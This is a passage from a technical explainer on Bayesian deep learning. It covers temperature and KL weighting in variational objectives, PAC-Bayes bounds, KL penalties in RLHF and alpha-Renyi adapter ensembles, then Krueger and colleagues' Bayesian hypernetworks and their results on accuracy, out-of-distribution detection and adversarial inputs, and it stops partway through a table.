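Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals g, so g is the unique minimiser of J. Physicists call g a Gibbs distribution, with L as the energy and T as the temperature. If q has to come from a limited family, minimising J selects the member with the smallest KL(q || g), so q still tends to be too narrow at every temperature.

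With the loss from the ELBO, g is proportional to (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T), which is the posterior when T = 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the posterior, and temperatures below 1 sharpen it into a "cold" posterior. Researchers disagree about the merits of cold posteriors.

Many methods put the multiplier on the whole KL term instead, and minimise E_q[−log p(D | w)] + β KL(q || prior). The same argument then gives a q proportional to p(D | w)^(1/β) p(w), in which β changes the strength of the data but not of the prior. The two multipliers have different effects in the one-weight model, where L(w) is (w − 1)² plus a constant:

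| Objective | Best q |
|---|---|
| T = 1, the negative ELBO | N(1, 0.5) |
| T = 0.1 | N(1, 0.05) |
| No entropy term | w = 1 exactly |
| T = 1, prior left out | N(2, 1) |
| KL weight β = 0.1 | N(1.82, 0.09) |

Lowering the temperature leaves the mean at 1, while lowering the KL weight also moves the mean towards the observation, y = 2. The multiplier that Hinton and van Camp raised from 0.05 to 1 was a KL weight. Leaving out the prior does relatively little harm here, because the single observation constrains the single weight. In the toy classifier, there would be no best q without the prior. The loss would not depend on w₂, so Z would be infinite, and the optimiser could keep lowering the objective by spreading q ever more widely over w₂.

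The average loss under a weight distribution q minus T times an entropy is a negative ELBO if T is 1, the entropy is that of q, and the loss is the negative log-prior plus the negative log-likelihood summed over all training examples. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change the best q.

The last condition rules out substituting the entropy of the input noise or of the predicted class probabilities. The noise that enters a hypernetwork has a fixed distribution, so its entropy is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. When w = μ + σε, the entropy of w is the entropy of ε plus log σ, and only the log σ term stops σ from shrinking. The corresponding term is hard to compute for larger hypernetworks, which is why Krueger and colleagues chose an invertible hypernetwork. The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is highest when every sampled network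 outputs 0.5, so rewarding it favours networks that all make the same uncertain prediction over networks whose predictions are confident but conflicting.

### Averaged losses and the factor 1/N

Deep-learning code usually averages the loss over examples, whereas the ELBO uses the sum. Dividing L by the number of examples, N, while leaving the entropy with weight 1 is equivalent to minimising E_q[L(w)] − N H(q), which makes the temperature N instead of 1. To get the posterior from an averaged loss, the entropy must have weight 1/N.

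The error is large for any realistic dataset. Suppose the one-weight model has 100 observations at x = 1, with an average y of 2. The posterior is N(1.98, 0.0099). Averaging the whole loss but leaving the entropy at full weight gives N(1.98, 0.99), which has 100 times the variance. A more common version of the mistake is to average only the log-likelihood and add the full KL term. This gives N(1, 0.5), the posterior for a single observation, so the mean is also wrong and collecting more data would never narrow q.

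Some methods weight the loss instead of the KL divergence. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) minimise λ times the average loss plus the KL divergence to the prior, and usually set λ to N, the number of training examples. This is equivalent to weighting the KL divergence by N/λ relative to the summed loss. They add that other values of λ can help when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the process that produced the data.

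### Accuracy plus diversity

Deutsch (2018), in *Generating Neural Networks With Neural Networks*, arrived at a similar objective without starting from Bayes' rule. A useful weight generator should produce networks that are accurate and differ from each other, so Deutsch minimised λ times the average loss minus a measure of diversity, which he chose to be entropy. By the Gibbs result, the target distribution is proportional to exp(−λ × averaged loss). If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and λ equals N, the only difference from the ELBO is the missing prior.

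Deutsch tested the objective with a hypernetwork that turned 300 random numbers into all 20,018 weights of a small MNIST classifier. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so the two values of λ he used, 100,000 and 1,000, correspond to temperatures of about 0.6 and 60. Most of the results come from the higher temperature. Individual networks were less accurate at that setting, but Deutsch chose it because their accuracy was closer to that of networks from an earlier method based on normalising flows. A majority vote of 200 generated networks classified 99.14% of validation images correctly, compared with 99.28% for the earlier method. These figures show that the generated networks make partly different mistakes, but at a temperature of 60 their spread does not estimate the spread of the posterior.

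Deutsch argues that λ can be chosen freely because a neural network is only an approximation, so the strength of the update should depend on how much one trusts the model. This is a reason to depart from λ = N, but it does not determine which value to use.

Entropy also depends on the units of the weights. If we replace a weight w by v = 1,000w and adjust the network to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but the entropy rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The KL divergence to the prior does not change, because the densities of q and the prior shrink by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Deutsch makes the related point that entropy for continuous variables needs a reference distribution, and that using the prior as the reference recovers the variational objective.

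A fixed change of units only adds a constant to the objective, but in a ReLU network the generator can rescale the weights itself. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If the unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the entropy rises by 9 × log 10, or about 21 nats. Without a prior, the generator could raise its entropy indefinitely in this way without producing any new functions. Under a Gaussian prior, the penalty on large weights eventually outweighs the gain in entropy. Deutsch instead rescales the generated weights before measuring their entropy, so that in every layer but the last, the squared weights into each unit add up to the number of those weights.

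Rescaling doesn't remove every form of useless diversity. Deutsch suspected that a hypernetwork could vary some units freely and give them tiny outgoing weights, so that the variation has almost no effect on the output. A follow-up by Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang (2019), *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks*, proposes measuring diversity in the outputs instead. One option is the joint entropy of the generated networks' outputs on many inputs. This is high only when the networks differ, unlike the entropy of a single prediction, and symmetries of the weights do not affect it. However, it is not the entropy in the ELBO, which is over the weights.

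Deutsch also lists variance as a possible diversity term. In the one-weight model, a reward of c times the variance changes the variance-dependent part of the objective from s² to (1 − c)s², so the best variance is zero if c is below 1 and infinite if c is above 1. Entropy avoids this because its reward for extra spread diminishes as q widens. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) proves more generally that, among loss-independent penalties for moving away from a prior, only the KL divergence gives a bound on the log evidence that is exact at the Gibbs distribution for every possible loss. For any candidate q, the proof picks a loss whose Gibbs distribution is q, and the requirement that the bound be exact there determines the penalty's value at q.

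### Losses that are not likelihoods

The Gibbs argument does not require L to come from a likelihood, so generalised Bayesian methods replace the negative log-likelihood with any loss, such as the number of errors, and keep the KL term. The resulting distribution, called a Gibbs posterior, is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss/β). *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) describes it as the solution to an optimisation problem rather than an update of prior beliefs. With a general loss, β no longer has a natural value. A likelihood has a fixed scale because it is a probability, but counting each error as two points instead of one doubles the loss and makes q sharper without any change in the data.

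PAC-Bayes theory offers a separate justification for the same trade-off. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory gives guarantees about performance on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) includes a bound for losses between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of n training examples, every q satisfies

E_q[true loss] ≤ E_q[training loss] + λC²/(8n) + [KL(q || prior) + log(1/ε)]/λ

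Both losses are per-example averages. For a given λ, the q that minimises the right-hand side is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior times exp(−λ × training loss). *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) points out that such bounds hold for all q at once and need only the training sample, so they apply to whatever q an optimiser finds.

The λ that gives the best guarantee can differ from n, the value that matches the weighting in the ELBO. Suppose the loss is the error rate, n is 10,000, ε is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 100 nats. With λ = 10,000, the true error rate could exceed the training error rate by up to 0.135. With λ = 2,870, this margin falls to 0.072, and the KL weight rises from 1 to 3.5. The theorem requires choosing λ before seeing the data. According to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the gap for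 bounded losses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

This justification is more robust than the Bayesian one because it doesn't depend on the model or the prior being correct. But the guarantee covers only the average loss of networks drawn from q on new data from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs. It also doesn't ensure that the networks' predictions differ where uncertainty is warranted.

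### KL penalties in language-model training

The same mathematics appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a language model to produce text that a reward function scores highly. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this objective's optimum is the original model's distribution times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 1 the objective is an ELBO, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. The evidence is the event that the text is "optimal", which has probability exp(reward) for each text, so the rewards must not be positive.

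Without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward function that captured human preferences exactly. A hypernetwork collapses in the same way without an entropy term.

A small KL penalty may not prevent the policy from collapsing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every action some probability if the original policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But that probability can be tiny. If two equally likely texts have rewards of 0 and −1, the worse one has a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 0.1. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies that cannot, with rewards of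 0 or 1. If β is small enough, a policy that produces valid outputs more often scores higher on the objective than one that stays closer to the original model, however much closer it stays. The paper therefore predicts that a small β leads to loss of variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that the optimal distribution is proportional to the reward even without a penalty.

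The q in all this work is a distribution over texts, not weights, so its entropy does not measure disagreement between networks.

### Scoring the average instead of each network

The objectives so far score each sampled network separately and then average the scores. At prediction time, however, a Bayesian neural network averages the probabilities first. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average log loss is 2.31, but the log loss of their averaged prediction is only 0.69. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss.

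*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) scores the average, and minimises

−Σ log E_q[p(y | x, w)] + β KL(q || prior)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The Gibbs result no longer applies, because the value of a setting of the weights now depends on which others q contains. With unlimited data, the best q shrinks to a single point only if the model is well specified. Otherwise it generally stays spread out, and its averaged prediction is the best that any mixture of the available networks can give. Spread of this kind has a different meaning from spread in a posterior. It shows that no single setting of the weights is adequate, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

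The dependence on the whole of q also makes these distributions hard to sample, because ordinary sampling methods need the relative density of one setting at a time. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation whose density they can evaluate at a single setting. Previously, the main method with theoretical guarantees had to move a whole population of samples together.

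Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, connect the two kinds of scoring with a parameter α between 0 and 1. Their loss for one example is

−(1/α) log E_q[p(y | x, w)^α]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average log loss from the ELBO, and at α = 1 it is the log loss of the averaged prediction. For the two networks above, it approaches 2.31 as α goes to 0, and is 1.20 at α = 0.5 and 0.69 at α = 1. The full objective, which they call an α-Rényi objective, keeps the KL term.

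The paper illustrates the effect of α with an example that has two observations and three possible settings of the weights. A generalist gives each observation a probability of 0.3. Two specialists each give a different observation 0.9 and the other 0.01. With a uniform prior and a KL weight of 1, the Bayesian posterior makes the generalist ten times as probable as either specialist, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. But an equal mixture of the specialists gives each observation a probability of 0.455, which is better than the generalist's 0.3. The α-Rényi objective starts to favour the specialists when α exceeds about 0.56.

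For continuous weights, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues ignore the KL term and calculate the value of α above which some spread in the weights beats the single best setting. This threshold is 1 in a well-specified model, and misspecification can lower it. Their example is a regression with fixed noise variance σ², in which a random fraction ε of the points with positive x follow a line whose slope is steeper by a. When x is uniform between −1 and 1, the threshold is 5σ²/(5σ² + 3ε(1 − ε)a²). With σ = 1, ε = 0.2 and a = 5, it is 0.29. As α rises above the threshold, spread first becomes worthwhile in the weight that affects only positive x, so the sampled models' predictions differ only where x is positive.

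Cordero-Encinar and colleagues count this disagreement as epistemic, but the contamination in their example is random, and more data would not reveal which line the next point will follow. Under a model whose noise variance could grow with x, much of the same variability would count as aleatoric. The α-Rényi objective thus turns some randomness in the outcome into disagreement between models. This can be useful for flagging conflicting data, but it makes disagreement a less specific sign of too little training data.

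### Language-model adapters that specialise

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues apply the objective to LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. Several adapters share one base model, and q gives each equal probability. During training, each example affects an adapter in proportion to p(y | x, w)^α, so it most affects the adapters that already fit it well. This can confine a corrupted example to the one adapter that fits it, but if all the adapters fit it equally badly, the weighting protects none of them.

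If q consists of a few exact points, its entropy is minus infinity, so its KL divergence to any continuous prior is infinite. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues describe a way to smooth the points into a density, but their experiments use the simpler option of dropping the entropy and keeping the log-prior, which acts as weight decay. They acknowledge that nothing then explicitly prevents the adapters from collapsing together, and that diversity depends heavily on how the adapters are initialised. Without the entropy, the objective at α = 0 splits into a separate loss for each adapter, so the baseline is in effect a deep ensemble of adapters with weight decay. The experiments therefore do not compare the α-Rényi objective with a true ELBO.

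The experiments used the language models Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-1.5B and Nemotron-3-8B. In the first experiment, each model had eight adapters trained on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The adapters behaved almost identically at α = 0, but at α = 0.8 they specialised in different questions, mostly ones that the base model had answered incorrectly. The experiment measured specialisation as each adapter's share of the total probability that the adapters gave to the correct answer. This share does not show whether the averaged predictions were more accurate or better calibrated.

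The other experiment trained ten adapters per model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. Each adapter answered every prompt 12 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. Disagreement is the variance of the refusal rate across adapters:

| Model | Hard prompts, α = 0 | Hard prompts, α = 0.8 | Toxic prompts, α = 0 | Toxic prompts, α = 0.8 |
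|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

Disagreement roughly doubled in all three models on the hard prompts, which are near the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests. It barely changed on openly toxic prompts and stayed below 0.01 on the benchmark's large set of ordinary prompts. The average refusal rate on hard prompts also rose (from 0.232 to 0.297 for Phi-3-mini, for example), but this explains little of the increase in disagreement, even though a rate closer to one half allows more variance. As a share of the largest variance possible at each refusal rate, disagreement rose from 24–37% to 56–63%. Random variation from using only 12 answers can add at most about 0.02, which is also too little to explain the change, though it could account for most of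 Qwen2's disagreement on toxic prompts.

These results show that the objective concentrates disagreement on a category of prompts that people also find ambiguous. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues suggest using this disagreement to decide when a model should abstain or ask for clarification. That would work only if disagreement identified the individual prompts on which the model decides wrongly, and comparing average variance between categories does not test this.

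## What is a Bayesian hypernetwork, and how well did it work?

A Bayesian hypernetwork is a neural network that turns random noise into the weights of another network, called the primary network. It can represent correlated weights and several separate solutions, which a mean-field q cannot do because it draws independent noise for every weight. Krueger and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 and tested it on small image classifiers. It learned distributions that a mean-field q cannot represent and classified about as accurately as dropout, but MC dropout was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Later work has weakened the evidence that distributions over weights help against deliberate attacks.

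### Networks that output weights

The name "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016). Each layer of the primary network has an embedding, a short list of learned numbers, and a shared hypernetwork turns each embedding into the weights of that layer. Gradient descent trains the embeddings and the hypernetwork together on the primary network's loss. This version contains no noise, so after training, every layer of an image classifier has one fixed set of weights rather than a distribution over weights.

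Ha and colleagues wanted to train fewer parameters. On MNIST, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated a layer of 12,544 weights from an embedding of four numbers, and accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, generating 36 layers of a deep network reduced the number of trained parameters from 2.24 million to 0.15 million but raised the error rate from 5.66% to 7.23%. Ha and colleagues trace the general idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested in 1992 that one network could produce weight changes for another.

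Krueger and colleagues replaced the embedding with random noise, so each draw of noise gives a different primary network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists their method among the early ones that generate distributions over weights from Gaussian noise.

### Computing the density of generated weights

Sampling from a hypernetwork is easy, but the ELBO also contains the entropy of q, and estimating that requires the density q(w) at each sampled w. If many noise values produce the same weights, computing this density means integrating over all of them. Krueger and colleagues avoid the integral by making the hypernetwork invertible, so each setting of the weights comes from exactly one noise value.

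The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula. If the hypernetwork h stretches a small region of noise to twice its volume, the same probability covers twice the space, and the density halves. In general, for w = h(ε),

log q(w) = log q_ε(ε) − log |det J|

Here q_ε is the density of the noise, a standard normal distribution, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each weight with respect to each noise value. The absolute value of the determinant of J is the factor by which h scales volume around ε. Training doesn't require inverting h, because the ε that produced each w is already known.

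For a general matrix with D rows and columns, computing the determinant takes on the order of D³ operations, which is too many for a large network. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio had already found a way to keep this cheap for generating images, in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016). Their affine coupling layer splits its input into two parts, ε_A and ε_B. It leaves the first part alone, then scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

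w_A = ε_A

w_B = ε_B × exp(s(ε_A)) + t(ε_A)

The functions s and t can be ordinary neural networks. Since w_A does not depend on ε_B, the Jacobian is triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The log-determinant is therefore the sum of the outputs of s. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of transformed values. Stacking several layers and changing which part stays fixed lets every weight depend on every noise value, and the log-determinants of the layers add up.

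One coupling layer is enough for the pair of correlated weights that mean-field inference got wrong in an earlier section, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Take

w₁ = ε₁

w₂ = 0.9ε₁ + 0.436ε₂

The variance of w₂ is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, and its correlation with w₁ is 0.9, so this q is the exact posterior. It gives the correct variance of 3.8 for w₁ + w₂, where the mean-field q gave 0.38. The log-determinant is log 0.436, or −0.83, so the correlation lowers the entropy by 0.83 nats compared with two independent weights of the same variance.

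Bayes by Backprop is the special case of a Bayesian hypernetwork with no coupling layers. It computes each weight separately as wᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, so the Jacobian is diagonal and its log-determinant is the sum of log σᵢ.

Krueger and colleagues also tried inverse autoregressive flows (IAF), in which the scale and shift of each output depend on all the earlier noise values instead of on a fixed half. The Jacobian is again triangular. IAF is slow at computing the density of an arbitrary point, but variational inference needs the density only at points the hypernetwork has just generated. IAF generally performed better than Real NVP in their experiments.

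### One random scale per unit

Generating every weight of a realistic network would still require an enormous hypernetwork. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 800 units, and ten outputs has 784 × 800 + 800 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 1,275,200 weights, plus 1,610 biases. Krueger and colleagues computed s and t with networks of 200 hidden units. If a single such network produces both, a coupling layer for all the classifier's weights needs about 383 million parameters. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, had rejected applying normalising flows directly to weight matrices because it "quickly becomes very expensive".

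Krueger and colleagues reduced the cost with a technique that Salimans and Kingma had introduced to speed up ordinary training, in *Weight Normalization* (2016). It writes the weights coming into each unit as

w = g × v/‖v‖

The vector v/‖v‖ has length 1 and gives the direction of the unit's weights, while the number g gives their scale. The hypernetwork generates only the scales. The directions and biases are ordinary parameters with one trained value each. Ha and colleagues had used a similar method to save memory in recurrent networks, where their hypernetwork rescaled each row of a weight matrix instead of generating the whole matrix.

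The digit classifier has 800 + 800 + 10 = 1,610 units, so the hypernetwork generates 1,610 random numbers instead of about 1.28 million. Each coupling layer then has about 0.48 million parameters, so a hypernetwork with eight coupling layers still has about three times as many parameters as the primary network.

### The training objective and one update

Let v stand for all the directions, c for the biases, and g = h(ε) for the generated scales. The objective is

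E_ε[log p(D | g, v, c) + log p(g) − log q_ε(ε) + log |det J|]

The prior p(g) is a standard normal distribution for each scale. Because |g| is the length of a unit's weight vector, the prior acts as weight decay. Training maximises the objective over v, c and the parameters of the hypernetwork. For the digit classifier with 50,000 training images and minibatches of 128, one update goes as follows:

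1. Draw 1,610 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Pass them through the coupling layers to get the scales, and add up the outputs of s along the way to get log |det J|.
3. Multiply each unit's direction by its scale and run the 128 images through the resulting network.
4. Multiply the log-likelihood of the minibatch by 391, the number of minibatches, so that it stands for the whole training set. Add log p(g) − log q_ε(ε) + log |det J|.
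5. Backpropagate to v, c and the hypernetwork's parameters, and adjust all of them to raise the result.

All 128 images share one draw of noise, so they also share one primary network. Krueger and colleagues tried a separate draw for each image and noticed no benefit.

The objective is a lower bound on log p(D | v, c), the log evidence for given directions and biases. In ordinary variational inference the log evidence is constant, so any rise in the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. Here training also changes v and c, which changes the log evidence. The objective can therefore rise because the directions fit the data better, without q getting closer to the posterior over the scales.

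Bayesian hypernetworks were difficult to train. Krueger and colleagues recommend small initial weights in the hypernetwork, to limit the effect of the noise early on, and report that weight normalisation inside the hypernetwork greatly stabilised training. They also found it critical to clip the predicted class probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the loss on any one example at 6.9 nats. In *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks*, Lipson, Flokas and Chang later found that part of the reason for such difficulties is that standard initialisation methods make a hypernetwork generate primary-network weights of the wrong size. Their corrected methods led to more stable weights and faster training.

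### What the fixed directions leave out

Because each unit has only one trained direction, every sampled network responds to the same patterns in its input. The samples differ only in how strongly each unit responds, and in the sign of the response if g changes sign, so they don't capture uncertainty about which patterns matter.

In the toy classifier from the first section, the training data do not constrain w₂. But if a hypernetwork generates a single scale g for both w₁ and w₂, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ is the same in every sampled network, so data that determine w₁ also determine g and w₂. For example, if w₁ is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trained direction makes w₂ a third of w₁, then w₂ is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Almost every sampled network then gives class A a probability of about 0.99 on the strange input with x₂ = 4.6, whereas half of the networks sampled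 from the exact posterior would favour class B.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling device restricts q, but argue that it balances computation and flexibility well. Their evidence is a curve-fitting problem with 50 training points, originally from Blundell and colleagues. A hypernetwork that generated only the scales gave very similar uncertainty bands to one that generated all the weights, and both sets of bands widened away from the data. However, each input in this problem is a single number, so each unit in the first layer has only one incoming weight. The direction of that weight is just its sign, and generating its scale is the same as generating the weight. This problem therefore cannot reveal the loss that occurs in the toy classifier, where the training data cover some directions of the input space and miss others. The training data for an image classifier with 784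 input pixels miss many directions.

### Covering two solutions

Krueger and colleagues showed that their q can have several modes by training a network with two weights, y = abx, on data generated by y = x plus noise. All pairs with ab = 1 fit the data equally well. Among these pairs, a Gaussian prior favours those with the smallest a² + b², which are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, so the posterior has two modes. A mean-field Gaussian can cover only one of them, but samples from the trained hypernetwork fell around both.

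The signs of a and b have to match, so giving each weight two modes is not enough. If a and b were independent and each equally likely to be near 1 or −1, ab would be near −1 half the time, and those networks would predict roughly y = −x. Two coupling layers can make the signs match. The first leaves ε₁ alone and shifts b to about 1 if ε₁ is positive and about −1 if it is negative. The second leaves b alone, shrinks the noise in a, and shifts a to match the sign of b. The shift has to be a continuous function, so noise values very close to zero produce pairs between the two solutions. An invertible hypernetwork can make these pairs rare but can't eliminate them.

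The example shows that the method can represent distributions that Bayes by Backprop cannot, but not that this improves predictive uncertainty. Both modes give the same function, y = x, so a q that covered only a = b = 1 would make equally good predictions for every input. Krueger and colleagues also report many statistically significant correlations between scales in a larger network, but significance doesn't measure how strongly the correlations affect the predictions.

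### Accuracy on familiar images

Krueger and colleagues measured classification accuracy with different numbers of Real NVP coupling layers, on the full MNIST training set, on CIFAR-10, and on the first 5,000 MNIST images:

| Coupling layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 MNIST images, 800 units per layer | 5,000 MNIST images, 1,200 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.28% | 67.83% | 92.06% | 90.91% |
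| 2 | 98.39% | – | – | – |
| 4 | 98.47% | 74.77% | – | – |
| 6 | 98.59% | – | – | – |
| 8 | 98.63% | 74.90% | 94.25% | 96.27% |
| 12 | – | – | 96.16% | 96.51% |
| Dropout | 98.73% | 74.08% | 95.58% | 95.52% |
| Ordinary training | – | 72.75% | – | – |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of layers. On MNIST, the gains were larger with 5,000 images than with the full training set. The shape of the approximate posterior q should matter more when there are fewer data to determine the weights. Hypernetworks with inverse autoregressive flows (IAF) consistently beat the other methods in ten repetitions of the small-data experiment.

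On the full MNIST set, the hypernetwork with eight coupling layers and dropout differed by only 10 of the 10,000 test images, too few to rank the two. On CIFAR-10, independent noise made the version without coupling layers five points worse than ordinary training. Adding coupling layers recovered that loss and gained about two points over ordinary training. The primary network was also small for its time. The deep network that Ha and colleagues used as their baseline in 2016 classified more than 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

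The comparison with Bayes by Backprop depends on the prior. Krueger and colleagues quote its MNIST accuracy as 98.01%, which Blundell and colleagues obtained with 800 units per layer and a Gaussian prior. With their mixture prior, the same network reached 98.66%, about the same as the hypernetwork with eight coupling layers. In this case, a better prior improved accuracy about as much as a more flexible q did.

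None of these figures measures uncertainty directly, and the experiments did not measure calibration or include a comparison with deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), researchers widely regard deep ensembles as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation.

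### Learning from few labels

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next. Good uncertainty estimates should help, because a label is most useful where the model has learned least. Krueger and colleagues repeated an MNIST experiment by Gal, Islam and Ghahramani. The model started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and added ten at a time, training for 50 passes through the labelled data between additions. It chose images either at random or by the mutual information between the prediction and the weights.

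Hypernetworks did badly at first, then overtook the other methods after a moderate number of additions to the training set. Gal and colleagues had restarted training from random weights after every addition, but the hypernetworks performed well only if training continued from the current weights. The other methods did worse when training continued than when it restarted, so a comparison in which every method continues favours the hypernetwork.

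The hypernetworks also did better when the images were chosen at random, so at least part of their advantage came from learning better from a few labels rather than from choosing more useful images to label. This is consistent with their accuracy on 5,000 images. The results are averages of only three runs, and this type of experiment is sensitive to details of the code. For an ordinary network without sampled weights, the mutual information is exactly zero for every image, so choosing by it should be the same as choosing at random. But tiny numerical errors made the computed values differ, and choosing by these errors worked better than choosing at random.

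### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To test detection, Krueger and colleagues trained on MNIST digits and then mixed the test digits with images of other kinds. They tried several uncertainty scores and found that the best was the confidence of the averaged prediction. The AUROC with this score was as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Bayesian hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
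| Uniform noise | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.892 |
| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 0.956 | 0.987 | 0.966 |
| notMNIST (letters A to J) | 0.811 | 0.978 | 0.901 |

The hypernetwork beat the ordinary network clearly on notMNIST and slightly on three of the other sets. It matched MC dropout only on uniform noise. On notMNIST, the hypernetwork gave a randomly chosen digit lower confidence than a randomly chosen letter about one time in ten, compared with one time in 45 for MC dropout. Krueger and colleagues report that MC dropout did significantly better on this task.

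This result suggests that a more flexible q does not automatically give better uncertainty. MC dropout has a much cruder q, which switches each unit on or off at random with a probability fixed in advance. But switching off units changes which patterns contribute to a prediction, and it does so by the same amount however much data there is. The hypernetwork learns how much to vary its scales, and the training data can make that variation small. This may explain part of the difference, though Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

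They also ran a harder test, in which they left one digit out of the training set and used it as the unfamiliar class. A left-out digit has the same size, stroke width and background as the training images, so a detector can't rely on such superficial differences. The AUROC varied widely with the digit:

| Left-out digit and score | Ordinary network | MC dropout | Hypernetwork, 4 layers | Hypernetwork, 8 layers |
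|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, confidence | 0.930 | 0.931 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| 4, confidence | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| 4, mutual information | – | 0.893 | 0.743 | 0.843 |
| 5, confidence | 0.885 | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Average of all ten, confidence | 0.935 | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| Average of all ten, mutual information | – | 0.954 | 0.928 | 0.933 |

Averaged over the ten digits, the two hypernetworks did no better than a network with a single set of weights. They were the best of the methods on the digit 3, but did much worse than the ordinary network on the digit 4. Many handwritten 4s look like 9s, so a network that has never seen a 4 may confidently classify them as 9s. If all the sampled networks make this mistake, their average will be confident too.

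Krueger and colleagues conclude from this test that scores based on the spread of the samples are beneficial. One such score, mutual information, improved on confidence for the digit 4 with eight coupling layers. Over all ten digits, however, it made no difference to the hypernetwork with eight layers and improved MC dropout by only 0.002. Going from four to eight coupling layers raised the AUROC for the digit 4 but lowered it for the digit 5.

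### Detecting deliberate attacks

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Krueger and colleagues used this method to attack MNIST classifiers and checked whether they could detect the altered images from the classifiers' uncertainty.

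As the alterations grew, accuracy fell and uncertainty rose. Mutual information rose strongly for the hypernetworks but not for MC dropout. Hypernetworks with IAF were consistently better than MC dropout at detecting altered images and classification errors. This was their clearest advantage, and the paper's abstract describes it as a better defence against adversarial inputs.

The attack was weak in several respects. It took a single step, whereas stronger attacks take many. It used the gradient from one sampled network, although the classifier averaged predictions over many. It was also designed only to cause errors, not to keep the uncertainty low. In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues kept the single step and the same aim but averaged the gradient over 32 sampled networks. This reduced accuracy further but made the altered images easier to detect.

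Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested stronger attacks in *Attacking Bayes*. They trained classifiers with HMC, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, which places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their attacks averaged over ten sampled networks at every step. The first was the single-step method, the second took 40 small steps to cause errors, and the third added 40 more steps to lower the uncertainty.

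To measure detection, they mixed equal numbers of normal and altered images, rejected between 0% and 99% of them in order of uncertainty, and averaged the accuracy on the images that remained. When every altered image fools the classifier, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and the worst possible detector scores 12.5. These are the results for a small convolutional network on MNIST:

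| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 1 step | Accuracy, 40 steps | Detection, 1 step | Detection, 40 steps | Detection, attack on uncertainty too |
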